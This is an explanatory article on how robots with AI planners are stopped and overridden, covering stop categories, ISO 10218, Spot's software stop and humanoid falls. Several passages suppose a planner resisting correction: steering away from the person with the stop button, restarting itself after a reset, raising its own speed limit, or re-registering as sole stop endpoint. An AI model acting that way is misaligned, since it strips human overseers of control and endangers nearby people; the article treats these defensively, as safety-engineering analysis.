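# Human override and interruption of AI planners in physical robots

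## How a robot is stopped, and where its planner sits

An industrial robot traditionally repeats movements that an engineer has programmed in advance. Newer machines take a goal instead, such as "bring these glasses to the table", and software called the AI planner works out the steps. The planner is often a language model or a policy learned from data, and its objective is the goal, instruction or reward it pursues. People near such a machine still need to be able to halt it or change what it is doing. An interruption is any halt or change that comes from outside the planner, and an override is a human command that takes precedence over the planner's choice. Engineers have long built stop controls into machinery, but the detailed standards for these controls mostly concern the motors. Deciding what should happen to the objective when the motors stop is a newer problem.

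Suppose a robot with an arm on a wheeled base is carrying a tray of full glasses from a kitchen to a table, and halfway there somebody tells it to stop. The wheels should clearly stop turning. The arm is harder, because its motors are holding the tray up and keeping it level, and the order does not specify whether they should continue. It also does not specify whether anyone still wants the glasses at the table, or who may tell the robot to move again.

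### From the planner to the motors

An AI planner normally picks skills rather than running the motors itself. A skill is one action from a list that engineers have prepared, such as grasping a cup or driving to a table. A motion controller turns the skill into a path, and the path into a stream of positions for each joint and wheel. Drives, the power electronics that feed the motors, turn those positions into current. Robotics has long separated task planning from motion control, and *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) credits this separation with making robots more robust and their parts easier to reuse.

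*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chain built on a real arm, a UR3e from Universal Robots. In one version, a language model at the top breaks a spoken request into subtasks. A second language-model agent matches each subtask to a tool from a fixed set, and the motion-planning package MoveIt2 works out the joint angles and avoids collisions. The language model never writes code for the motors. In the paper's tests, a step took about seven seconds on average and required two requests to the language model, so a stop command that had to wait its turn in that loop would be nearly useless.

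The usual remedy is a safety controller, a separate device that reads the stop buttons and scanners and acts directly on the drives. In one maker's drives, described in SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions*, an external safety controller or relay switches off an input on the drive, which then stops supplying the motor with the power that generates torque. The planner is not part of this circuit, so the wheels stop even if it is halfway through composing a plan, frozen, or still sending commands to carry the tray to the table.

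Sangchai and colleagues gave the spoken word "stop" its own channel, which bypasses the language models and halts the arm with an average delay of 1.41 seconds. A robot crossing a room at half a metre per second covers about 70 centimetres in that time. They conclude that human intervention takes precedence however complex the planner's current task is. That seems right for the planner, but the channel still depends on a microphone and speech-recognition software, and the published recognition results for "Stop" cover only one utterance from each of three people. It would be unwise to replace a button with a channel like this.

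Some designs add a layer that corrects the planner's commands without waiting for a person. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes doing this with control barrier functions. These replace each command from the software above with the nearest command in a set that keeps the robot safe. If the motion controller commands one metre per second while a guest is standing close by, the layer might reduce the speed to 0.3. If correction is not enough, the layer can bring the robot to a safe stop. The guarantee against collisions holds only under certain assumptions, including that the robot stays below a set maximum speed and that its surroundings are of a kind the designers allowed for. Unless the system is set up to notify the planner of a correction, the planner can detect only that a skill is running late, without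 the reason.

### The three stop categories

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power supplied to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that produce motion. In the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), stop category 0 is "stopping by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators". Category 1 is "a controlled stop with power available to the machine actuators to achieve the stop", followed by "removal of power when the stop is achieved". Category 2 is "a controlled stop with power remaining available to the machine actuators".

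According to a note beneath these definitions, it can be enough to remove the power that generates torque or force, so the computers may stay on. A category 0 stop can therefore leave the planner running, with its objective intact, while the motors have no power.

A second standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines the matching functions inside the drive. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* pairs category 0 with Safe Torque Off, category 1 with Safe Stop 1 and category 2 with Safe Stop 2. Manufacturers do not always follow this pairing. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, for example, describes the company's category 2 stops as either Safe Stop 1 or Safe Stop 2 type.

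Safe Torque Off only removes the motor's torque. The machine may coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the area until it has stopped. Gravity still acts on the machine, so Pilz advises mechanical brakes wherever an outside force could move it. This applies to an arm holding up a tray. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, in a category 0 stop each joint of the company's arms brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.

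Under Safe Stop 1, the motors slow the arm down, and then the power goes off. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the power goes off after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. On the equipment that Schneider Electric describes, the slowdown does not count as safety-relevant, so people cannot rely on it being smooth as much as they can rely on the power cut that follows. Safe Stop 2 leaves the motors on, and the safety system then has to check that the arm stays where it stopped.

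For the robot with the tray, the consequences would be roughly these:

| Stop category | Drive function | Arm | Tray | Planner's record of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe Torque Off | Joints brake separately and hard; the arm may leave its path | Jolts; glasses may slide or fall | Still shows a delivery under way, which may now be false |
| 1 | Safe Stop 1 | Slows along its path, then rests on its brakes | Probably stays level | Still roughly accurate, but the robot needs power back before it can move |
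| 2 | Safe Stop 2 | Slows along its path; motors hold it in place | Stays level | Still roughly accurate; the robot could continue from the same point |

None of these stops writes anything into the planner's record. The planner has called the skill "carry the tray to the table" and has received no result. Unless engineers have set up a separate message to report the stop, the planner may treat the missing result as a failed attempt and call the skill again, possibly after the glasses have fallen to the floor. A Category 2 stop disrupts the task least, but it leaves the motors powered next to whoever asked for the stop.

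The standard allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, except where cutting the power would create new risks. The power may then stay on, provided that the system monitors the standstill and safely removes the power if the standstill fails. Suppliers' guidance can be stricter. Lenze's *Stop categories*, for instance, rules out category 2 for emergencies altogether. The robot standard ISO 10218 distinguishes emergency stops, which a person triggers, from protective stops, which a scanner or similar device triggers, and from normal stops for everyday use.

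The rules on restarting are just as strict. In the text BSI published, an emergency stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the device where it began. The reset only permits a restart, and a separate command must start the motion. The arm that Sangchai and colleagues built resumes when the user says "OKAY", so one word both resets the stop and starts the motion. They call this an emergency-stop function, but it would not meet the rule. A bystander who said "okay" to a colleague might restart the arm while someone's hand was still near the gripper.

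A radio remote with a flat battery cannot send a stop, so the standard calls for the machine to stop automatically once it has been out of contact for a time that the risk assessment sets. The standard also allows for the machine possibly needing to reach a predetermined state first, which for the tray could mean resting on the nearest flat surface. When contact returns, the machine must stay still until someone deliberately starts it.

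### How reliably a stop must work

Buttons stick and relays weld shut. The standard ISO 13849-1 deals with this by grading each safety function, such as a stop, with a performance level (PL) from a to e. The grade depends partly on how often, on average, the function would suffer a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to work when someone needs it. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the ranges per hour of operation:

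- PL a: from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴
- PL b: from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵
- PL c: from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶
- PL d: from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶
- PL e: from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷

The highest rate of dangerous failures in level a is one in about 14 months of continuous running, compared with one in about 114 years in level d.

Designers can find the level they need from a risk graph, which Certifico reproduces. They rate how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether those people could get out of the way. The levels range from a, for slight injury, rare exposure and a fair chance of escape, to e, for serious injury, frequent exposure and almost no chance of escape.

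The grade applies to the whole chain, from the event that triggers the stop to the part that cuts the power. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, explains that the preferred method is to add up the failure frequencies of the parts. If a button, a safety relay and a drive input each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, each part is within the range for level d, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ puts the chain at level c.

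The 2023 edition also calls for designers to write down what triggers each safety function, what reaction must follow, how long the reaction may take and under what conditions the machine may restart. For the tray robot, an entry might specify that when someone presses the button on the base, the wheels must stop and the arm must hold the tray level within half a second, and that the robot may restart only after someone has checked the floor for broken glass. To write such an entry, the designer must name a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone. It is not obvious that cutting all the power would put the tray robot in such a state.

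DGUV reports that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. This does not prohibit such software, but an engineer who routed a stop through a language model would have to show how reliable it was without any rules written for that purpose. The simplest solution is to keep the planner out of the stop path.

A performance level rates how reliable a stop is, not how gentle, though the two are often confused. Even a level e stop can be abrupt enough to drop every glass. The "Category 3" that often appears beside a performance level on a data sheet refers to the architecture of the control system, in which a single fault cannot disable the safety function. Universal Robots warns against the common mistake of reading it as a stop category.

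### What the person may have meant

Someone who shouts "stop" at a robot could mean several things. In the strict sense, a stop only ends the robot's motion and leaves the future of the task open. A pause keeps the task active, and the robot resumes once it has permission. The "STOP" and "OKAY" pair on the robot arm at Chulalongkorn University, where Sangchai and colleagues work, amounts to a pause.

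Cancelling withdraws the robot's objective. If the robot is carrying a tray of glasses when its delivery is cancelled, it has a new task of putting the tray down, and either a person or the planner must choose where.

Redirecting the robot means changing its objective or its plan, for example by changing the destination from the table to the terrace. The robot may not need to come to rest. Sangchai and colleagues demonstrated a modest version, in which the user told the planner to swap the order of its actions and it produced a new sequence before the arm had moved. Once the robot has lifted the tray, it has already carried out part of the old plan, and the new plan has to start from there.

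Manual control goes further, since the person now chooses the movements instead of the planner. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, states in its technical manual that a worker teaching a robot in manual mode must have control of the robot and the equipment around it. Where a machine's modes need different protective measures, IEC 60204-1 calls for a selector that locks in each position, or some other means of restricting who can use which functions. Choosing a mode must not by itself start any movement. The standard also describes hold-to-run controls, which move the machine only while the person keeps pressing them. When the person returns control to the planner, the tray may be somewhere the planner never sent it.

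The stop category does not indicate which of these orders the person gave. A robot can resume its delivery after a category 0 stop if someone restores the power and the glasses are intact. After a category 2 stop, the owner can cancel the delivery permanently even though the motors still have power. A stop button wired only to the drives therefore stops the robot's motion without determining what happens to its task.

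### Whether the planner has a reason to resist

People's ability to stop the robot depends on its drives, relays and brakes, so an engineer can assess it without knowing what the planner is for. Checking whether the planner has a reason to avoid the stop, or to undo it afterwards, requires looking at the planner's objective. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it or trying to cause it. Corrigibility does not compensate for failed brakes, and a planner may still not be corrigible even if the robot has a level e stop circuit.

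Suppose the tray robot earns a reward for every glass that reaches the table before eight o'clock, and being stopped reduces its reward. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans could favour routes that keep well away from the person who tends to press the button, so the button would get less use even though it still worked perfectly.

Whether a planner can undo a stop depends on which commands it can call. The standard requires that a reset not restart the machine, and for radio controls its example of the deliberate action needed to restart is a person pressing a start button. It was not written with a planner in mind. If engineers have made the start command one of the planner's skills, then once a person resets the emergency stop, perhaps only to clear the alarm, the planner can issue the start command itself and continue to the table.

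## A collaborative robot arm under ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It excludes service robots to which the public has access, so it would not cover the tray-carrying robot in a restaurant. Suppose instead that a glassware factory mounts an arm from Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, on a bench to pack drinking glasses into boxes. A worker stands beside it folding the boxes, and an AI planner chooses which glass the arm picks up next and where it goes.

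The standard has two parts, and new editions of both replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, which also includes the gripper, the glasses, the program and whatever protects people from the arm. Part 2 mostly concerns integrators, the companies that build such installations, but Nelson Shea points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a factory that assembles its own equipment has to meet it too.

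ISO sells the full text. The free previews contain the table of contents, the scope and some definitions, but they end before the clauses on stopping. The public knows about those clauses from manufacturers' documents and from committee members. These members include Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group but also works for Universal Robots, and Matthias Umbreit, who wrote IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

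According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last modified in May 2026, the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has certified the company's current arms to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, and the company aims for certification to the 2025 edition by January 2027.

### What triggers each stop

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button, which may be on the teach pendant, the handheld panel used for programming the arm, or on a separate unit that the integrator has connected. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes this as a category 1 stop, in which the safety system checks that all the joints have stopped before the motors lose power. The stop also cuts power to the electrical connections at the tool, so a gripper that needs electricity to stay closed could drop its glass.

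A device usually triggers a protective stop. The arm halts automatically if the worker reaches through a light curtain or a laser scanner detects her too close to the bench. On this arm, a protective stop is a category 2 stop. The motors stay on, the controller keeps the trajectory it was following, and the tool connections are unaffected, so the glass stays in the gripper. The arm's certificate suggests that category 2 was acceptable under the 2011 edition. A superseded draft of the new Part 1 (ISO, 2020) listed category 2 stops among the subjects under revision.

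The terms for this function are easy to confuse. Universal Robots calls it a "safeguard stop", which it describes as one of the terms in use before 2006, and equates it with ISO's protective stop. An annex to the European edition of ISO (2025), which matches the standard's clauses to the EU's Machinery Directive, pairs the protective stop with the directive's "operational stop". The company's FAQ also uses "protective stop" for what happens when the arm presses too hard against something, and the *Safety Functions Table* describes that kind of event as ending with the power off. Readers who see "protective stop" in this maker's documents therefore need to check whether the motors still have power.

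Umbreit gives the end of a shift as an example of when to use the normal stop, and explains that the arm should stop without letting go of its load. The new edition requires a safety function for this stop, partly so that people do not use the emergency button as an off switch. Umbreit does not give a stop category or performance level for it, and the *Safety Functions Table* has no separate entry for it. Nelson Shea writes that every manufacturer has gaps to fill before meeting the new edition. The normal stop may be one of Universal Robots' gaps, but neither source confirms it.

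| Stop | Trigger | Stop category | Default performance level | What the arm provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A person presses a button | 0 or 1 | PL c | Category 1, PL d |
| Protective | Usually a scanner, light curtain or similar device | 2 on this arm | PL d | Category 2, PL d |
| Normal | A person ends the work | Umbreit gives none | Umbreit gives none | No separate entry |

### The default performance levels

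The default levels in the table come from Umbreit's summary of Part 2. A designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment, which means more paperwork. The old edition required PL d for nearly everything. The new edition has a class of very weak robots that usually need only PL b, but Umbreit expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall outside it.

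Universal Robots exceeds the default for the emergency stop and meets it for the protective stop. It puts the rate of dangerous failures for each of the arm's safety functions below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one in about 630 years of continuous running. Level d requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour for the whole chain, which leaves at least 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the scanner, the wiring and anything else the integrator connects. The architecture of the whole chain must also meet the requirements for level d.

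Anyone who claims to comply with Part 2 must follow its table of safety functions. The table is in Annex C, "Safety function performance requirements", which the contents list of the published standard identifies as normative. Secondary sources disagree about this, and Umbreit's article describes the annex as informative, which would make the table guidance. The corresponding annex in Part 1 is also normative.

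The confusion may have arisen because a default that designers can depart from looks like advice, even when the procedure for departing from it is compulsory. Another possible source is that some annexes changed status during drafting. A later draft of Part 1 (ISO, 2021) labelled the annexes on safety function information and on verification as normative, but both became informative in the final text. Those are different annexes in a different part, so they are only weak evidence for this explanation.

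### Why a person with a button is not the main safeguard

Every robot that meets the standard has an emergency stop, but the standard does not rely on a person to watch the robot and step in. Many of the required means of stopping are automatic. The 2011 edition already required every robot to have at least one protective stop function for connecting external protective devices, according to the OPC Foundation's *7.9.1 Overview*.

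The lower default level for the emergency stop supports the same conclusion. Universal Robots warns customers not to use the emergency stop for safeguarding, because someone has to operate it by hand. The worker would have to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button before the arm reached her. A light curtain requires none of these steps, and people depend on it without thinking about it, so it makes sense to demand more reliability from the safeguarding function.

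Universal Robots counts 15 named safety functions in the new Part 1 and four in the old one, while Nelson Shea puts the new total at more than 20. Several functions in the contents list, such as speed monitoring and the limiting of stopping distance, work without anyone pressing a button. The arm on the bench checks the position and speed of each joint, the speed and force at the tool and elbow, and the momentum of the whole arm. It can slow down to stay within a limit, but if it exceeds one or detects a fault in its safety system, it makes a category 1 or category 0 stop.

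An operator can stop the arm without deciding to. The enabling switch on the teach pendant has three positions, and in manual mode the arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle one. If she lets go in surprise or clenches her hand in panic, the arm makes a category 2 stop. Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition requires this kind of switch.

The automatic stops respond only to hazards that engineers have described in advance, such as a person in the wrong place or an arm moving too fast. They won't trigger if an AI planner gets its instructions wrong and carefully packs wine glasses into boxes labelled for tumblers. The main safeguard against such mistakes is still a person who notices and intervenes.

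### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

Salespeople call arms like this one collaborative robots, or cobots. ISO deliberately avoids the term because, as both parts of the standard explain, only an application can be "developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application". *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines an application as the intended use of the robot. An application is collaborative if it includes at least one collaborative task, a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot and an operator are in the same safeguarded space.

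How dangerous the work is depends on more than the arm. ISO compares a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The glass-packing arm may be safe enough beside the worker as long as the glasses are whole. If one breaks in the gripper, the same arm moving at the same speed could cut the worker.

Most of the detailed rules for collaborative work come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO has largely incorporated into Part 2. Umbreit names three methods: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

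Under hand-guided control, the worker moves the arm by hand, perhaps to show it where a new size of box will stand. She must keep a control near the end of the arm pressed while guiding it. An enabling switch can replace this control if constant pressing would strain her hand. As Universal Robots describes the new requirements, the arm has its own speed limit in this mode and must move smoothly, without harmful vibration. Only one source may command the arm at a time, so the planner cannot move it while she is guiding it. The company is adding hand-guided control as part of its work towards certification.

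Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people but limits how hard. Part 2 distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps one, such as a hand against the bench. It also distinguishes force from pressure, which depends heavily on the choice of tool. A force of 100 newtons spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through the rim of a glass, touching a tenth of a square centimetre, gives 1,000. A force limit inside the arm would allow both contacts or neither, so the integrator has to assess the gripper and the glasses as well.

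When the arm exceeds its force limit, it stops and then backs off to where it was before. Universal Robots notes that the ordinary controller, not the safety function, makes this small retreat. It probably helps someone whose hand is against the bench, but nobody should count on it in a risk assessment.

The annex on separation distance is normative. The annex with the contact limits is informative, although the main text of Part 2 also has clauses on biomechanical limits.

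### A worked separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm from touching anyone while it is moving. A scanner measures the distance to the worker, and the arm must slow down or stop early enough to be at rest before she can reach it. The minimum distance must allow for everything that happens between when she gets too close and when the arm stops.

She keeps walking during that whole period. The arm keeps moving at full speed during the reaction time, while the scanner and controller process the signal, and then covers its stopping distance as it brakes. In symbols, the basic sum is

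S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards her, t_r the reaction time, t_s the time the robot spends braking and d_s its stopping distance.

Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.15 metres to stop. With steady braking, the arm averages half a metre per second while stopping, so braking takes 0.3 seconds and the whole stop takes 0.4 seconds. In that time she covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking, so together they close 0.89 metres. A real calculation also has to allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far she can reach into the scanner's zone before it detects her.

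If the arm slows to half a metre per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and about 0.04 metres, and the required distance falls to 0.49 metres. Most of this reduction comes from the worker having less time to walk before the arm stops.

The integrator could use this by having the scanner slow the arm when she approaches and stop it only when she comes closer. Universal Robots' arms have reduced limits for this purpose, which take effect within half a second of an external signal. In that time she could walk 0.8 metres and the arm could move 0.5 metres towards her. The slowdown would therefore have to begin when she is about 1.8 metres from the arm, or slightly farther to allow for the scanner's delay.

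All of this depends on the arm stopping as quickly as the calculation assumes, whatever path the planner has chosen. Universal Robots addresses this with limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The controller continuously calculates how long the arm would take to stop and slows it if that time gets too close to the limit. The company lists tolerances of 50 milliseconds and 40 millimetres for these limits. A cautious designer who added both would increase the first distance by 0.12 metres, to 1.01 metres.

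On the arm that Sangchai and colleagues built, the signal might have to wait for a seven-second planning step. In that case, the worker's walking alone could cover 11.7 metres before the arm came to rest.

### Resetting and restarting

An arm that restarts as soon as the cause of a stop disappears can be dangerous. If a light curtain covers the only entrance to a larger packing cell, a worker who walks through it stops the arm, but the beams clear once she is inside, next to the arm. A restart interlock keeps the arm still until someone resets the stop, preferably from a place with a view of the whole cell. A start interlock does the same when the machine first receives power. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition makes a safety-rated interlock mandatory, whereas the 2011 edition did not explicitly require one. Both parts of the standard have an informative annex on how to build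 these functions.

After a safeguard stop, the company's robot arm can resume automatically or wait for a manual reset. The company's FAQ lists the automatic option alongside the mandatory interlock without explaining how the two are compatible. Automatic resumption seems defensible where the device can detect a person for as long as she is in danger, as a scanner covering all the floor around the bench could, but not with the light curtain at the entrance.

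If the integrator chooses a manual reset, the arm responds only when the signal at its reset input changes from low to high. A steady high signal has no effect, so a reset button jammed in the pressed position cannot keep clearing later stops.

Whether the program can resume where it stopped depends mainly on whether the motors still have power. After a safeguard stop, the motors stay on, the safety system checks that the arm stays still, and the controller keeps the trajectory. ISO's 2020 draft similarly described a protective stop as one that "retains the program logic to facilitate a restart". After an emergency stop, the motors have no power, and someone has to restore it before any program can move the arm.

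| What happened | Motor power afterwards | What must happen before the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| The worker crossed a light curtain | On | The curtain clears and, if the integrator has required it, someone resets the stop; the arm can continue along its trajectory |
| The operator let go of the enabling switch in manual mode | On | She holds the switch in its middle position again |
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | Off | Someone resets the button, powers up the arm and gives a separate start command |
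| The arm exceeded a safety limit or detected a fault | Off | Someone deals with the cause, powers up the arm and starts it again |

Whether a stop cuts the power depends little on whether a person or a sensor caused it. For example, a person's hand on the enabling switch leaves the power on, while an automatic speed limit can cut the power.

Resuming after a stop is not always an advantage. While the arm is at a standstill, the worker may take the glass out of the gripper because she has seen a crack in it. When the light curtain clears, the arm finishes its movement with an empty gripper and no glass goes into the box. The reset correctly confirms that nobody is in the way, but it does not check whether the rest of the task still makes sense.

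The 2025 edition also requires a single point of control, meaning that only one source can command the arm at a time. Universal Robots explains that on its products, this source is either the person with the teach pendant or an external computer, and a safety-rated function enforces the restriction. The external computer needs explicit permission, and the person with the pendant can always take control back. An AI planner running on a separate computer would presumably count as external control, so the rule would give people a dependable override.

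The rule may not cover everything the planner can do. Industrial networks such as PROFINET fall outside it and can still carry data and input and output signals. A planner connected through such a network might still be able to open a gripper or start a conveyor while a person is moving the arm, and the integrator would have to check this separately.

### A planner that rewrites its own program

ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program. This causes no difficulty when an integrator writes a program for packing glasses, assesses the risks and leaves the program unchanged. But an AI planner may compose a new sequence for every box, and each new sequence changes part of the application that the integrator validated.

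The 2020 draft gives some idea of the committee's thinking. It distinguished the control program, which defines what the robot can do and which users do not usually modify, from the task program, which an integrator or user writes. It also recognised programming by "algorithm(s) with sensor data". That would easily cover a camera system that adjusts where the gripper closes, but it less clearly covers a language model that decides to empty the shelf in a different order or to push one box aside with the lid of another. Even if the planner is the user's tool and the user is therefore the author, the draft described program verification as running a program to confirm the robot's path and performance, which nobody can do for a program generated seconds before the robot acts on it.

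A practical workaround is to validate the arm's safety limits instead of each program. Universal Robots' arms can enforce up to eight safety planes, which are virtual walls, and limits on speed, force and stopping distance. These apply to every program, whether a person or an AI planner wrote it. If the integrator can show that no movement within the limits would injure the worker, the planner's choice of movements may not matter much.

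This works for hazards from the arm's motion but much less well for hazards from what the arm is holding. The arm checks its safety planes at the elbow, at the flange where the tool attaches, and at up to two more points that the integrator can define on the tool. If the arm picks up a rod that extends 30 centimetres beyond the last of these points, the end of the rod can be 30 centimetres past a safety plane while every monitored point is still on the permitted side. The new edition treats the load's mass and centre of gravity as safety parameters, which should help when the planner has the arm lift something unexpectedly heavy but would not help with a light piece of broken glass.

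The 2025 edition also requires a security assessment of the robot. Where a cyber threat could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must prevent unauthorised access to software and configuration data. This is clearly aimed at intruders, but a planner that the factory itself connected to the controller might also try to raise the speed limit, for example to finish an order on time. It would be sensible to give the planner no access to the safety settings.

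An integrator could go further and restrict the planner to skills and objects that the risk assessment has covered. New programs would only rearrange these, but the order can still affect safety. For example, picking up a glass and putting one down may each be safe, but the planner could combine them to stack glasses eight high at the edge of the bench. The published definitions do not specify how much rearranging creates a different application, so for now the integrator has to decide this in the risk assessment.

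## Legged robots and humanoids, which fall when power is cut

The glass-packing arm sits on a bench, so it stays where it is once its brakes close and its motors lose power. A walking robot has to keep itself upright. Its controller continually measures how the body is leaning and moves the joints to correct the lean, which engineers call active balance. This takes power even when the robot is standing still. A category 0 stop removes the power at once, so it can make a standing robot fall.

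A humanoid can still fall with its joints locked, just as a person who froze in mid-stride would topple. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers. They explain that a fixed arm with braked joints and no power is in a conventional safe state, but that anyone assessing a humanoid must assume a locked pose is unstable.

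Humanoids on the market or in development average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight, according to the same report. If a robot of that size toppled from rest like a rigid, evenly weighted column, the fall would release about 530 joules. Its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, given by √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the robot's height. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land less hard, but it could still trap a child or a pet underneath.

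### How Spot's software stop works

Customers can write their own programs for Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics. Suppose an AI planner has sent Spot to read pressure gauges around a chemical plant while a technician supervises from a laptop.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop based on permission that other programs must keep renewing. These programs, called endpoints, normally run on computers away from the robot. One endpoint could run on a laptop and another on a tablet in a control room.

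Setup begins with a configuration that lists the endpoints that should exist and the timeout for each, which is how long it may stay silent. Each endpoint then registers and starts to check in. The robot answers each check-in with a number called a challenge, and the next check-in must return that number with every binary digit flipped, so 1010 becomes 0101. A wrong response does not reset the timeout. A correct one shows that the endpoint is still receiving messages and responding to them, unlike a frozen program that keeps repeating its last message. The calculation is far too easy to serve as a password.

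The motors can have power only while every endpoint is registered, has checked in within its timeout and permits power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* explains that the robot turns off its motors if the laptop goes too long without checking in, or checks in but denies permission. This happens even if the tablet still permits power.

With a three-second timeout, a robot walking at one metre per second could cover three metres after losing contact before the stop began. A much shorter timeout would make the robot go down whenever the plant's wireless network faltered, possibly on a staircase. One endpoint has a special role in which the robot's firmware verifies its communications, and its timeout can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. If the technician chose that setting and the laptop lost its connection at eight in the morning, the laptop's permission would last until about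 two the next morning.

Even a well-chosen timeout only guards against a lost connection or a failed program. It does not detect that the technician has walked away, because the laptop keeps sending check-in messages.

### Cutting the power or sitting down first

An endpoint can send one of three levels. CUT removes power from the motors immediately. SETTLE_THEN_CUT tells the robot to try to stop and sit down, then cut the power. NONE means the endpoint isn't blocking power to the motors.

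Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting power makes Spot drop, and encourages programmers to have it sit first where possible. For normal stops, it recommends a separate command that sits the robot down gently before turning off the motors. It also advises programmers to use short-lived movement commands that the program keeps renewing, so that the robot stops if the program fails.

Boston Dynamics does not classify these methods by stop category in its descriptions, but they correspond roughly as follows:

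| Event | What Spot does | Closest stop category |
|---|---|---|
| An endpoint sends CUT | Loses motor power and drops | 0 |
| An endpoint sends SETTLE_THEN_CUT | Tries to stop and sit, then loses motor power | 1 |
| A program sends the everyday power-off command | Sits down gently, then loses motor power | 1 |
| A program stops renewing its movement commands | Stops moving, presumably with the motors still on | 2 |

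An operator can easily trigger an abrupt cut by accident. Setting a new configuration clears the robot's registered endpoints and makes it behave as if one of them had sent CUT. If a technician tried to add a colleague's tablet as an endpoint while Spot was climbing stairs, the robot would fall.

### Who may command Spot, and who may restart it

A program must acquire a lease before it can command Spot. The lease determines which program may give the robot orders, much as the single point of control does for an industrial arm. An endpoint for the software stop needs configuration, registration and check-ins but no lease, so the technician's laptop can stop the robot while the planner's program holds the lease.

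This protection disappears if the planner's program is the only endpoint. Boston Dynamics describes a simple setup in which one program writes the configuration and registers itself as the sole endpoint. The same program can also hold the lease, turn on the motors and send commands. The robot stops if that program crashes, but if it keeps running and sends bad commands, nobody else can withhold permission through this service.

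Restarting takes several steps, as it does on the arm. When an endpoint changes its level back to NONE, the motors are allowed to have power again but do not turn on. A program must send a power command and then tell the robot to stand and walk. These steps don't require a person, so a planner with access to the power command could restart the robot once the technician's laptop sends NONE.

Spot gives a planner better information than the tray-carrying robot had. Programs can read the name and status of every emergency stop and whether the motors have power, so a well-designed planner could detect that a person had stopped it and avoid recording a failed attempt. Some faults block further commands until they are cleared, but a program may be able to clear them itself and continue. It would be sensible for engineers to let only a person issue the power command or clear faults after an emergency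 stop.

They should also check whether the planner's program can replace the stop configuration. Replacing it would first cut motor power, but the program might then register itself as the only endpoint and start again without the laptop. Boston Dynamics lists two restrictions on configurations, which concern the special endpoint and its timeout, and neither limits who may write a configuration.

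Up to version 3.2 of its software, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up the software stop service. Since version 3.3, the robot can operate without the service, and a configuration with no endpoints is acceptable.

A hardware stop is a separate device. Spot can have several hardware and software stops at once, and any active one prevents the motors from turning on. A technician arriving at the plant with a laptop therefore needs to know which stops the robot has. Boston Dynamics calls the software service a "secondary keep-alive mechanism" and gives no performance level in its description of the service.

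### Bringing a humanoid to rest

A humanoid walks on two feet and carries its weight high above them. If its joints halted mid-step, the body would continue forward over the supporting foot and fall. To stop without falling, the robot has to plan a movement that brings its centre of gravity to rest before the power goes off.

A simplified model shows why this can take another step. Treat the robot as a single weight at a constant height z, supported by a leg that weighs nothing. If the weight is moving at speed v, it can come to rest over a foot placed at a distance

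d = v × √(z/g)

ahead of it. Roboticists call this place the instantaneous capture point. If the foot lands closer, the weight passes over it and keeps falling forwards. If it lands further away, the weight slows down too early and tips back.

With its centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the floor, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has a capture point about 9 centimetres ahead. If its foot extends 12 centimetres in front of its centre of gravity, it can stop without stepping by pressing down with its toes. At one metre per second, the capture point is about 30 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to take a step. A person directly in front who shouts "stop" may therefore see a leg swing towards them, and this could be the correct response.

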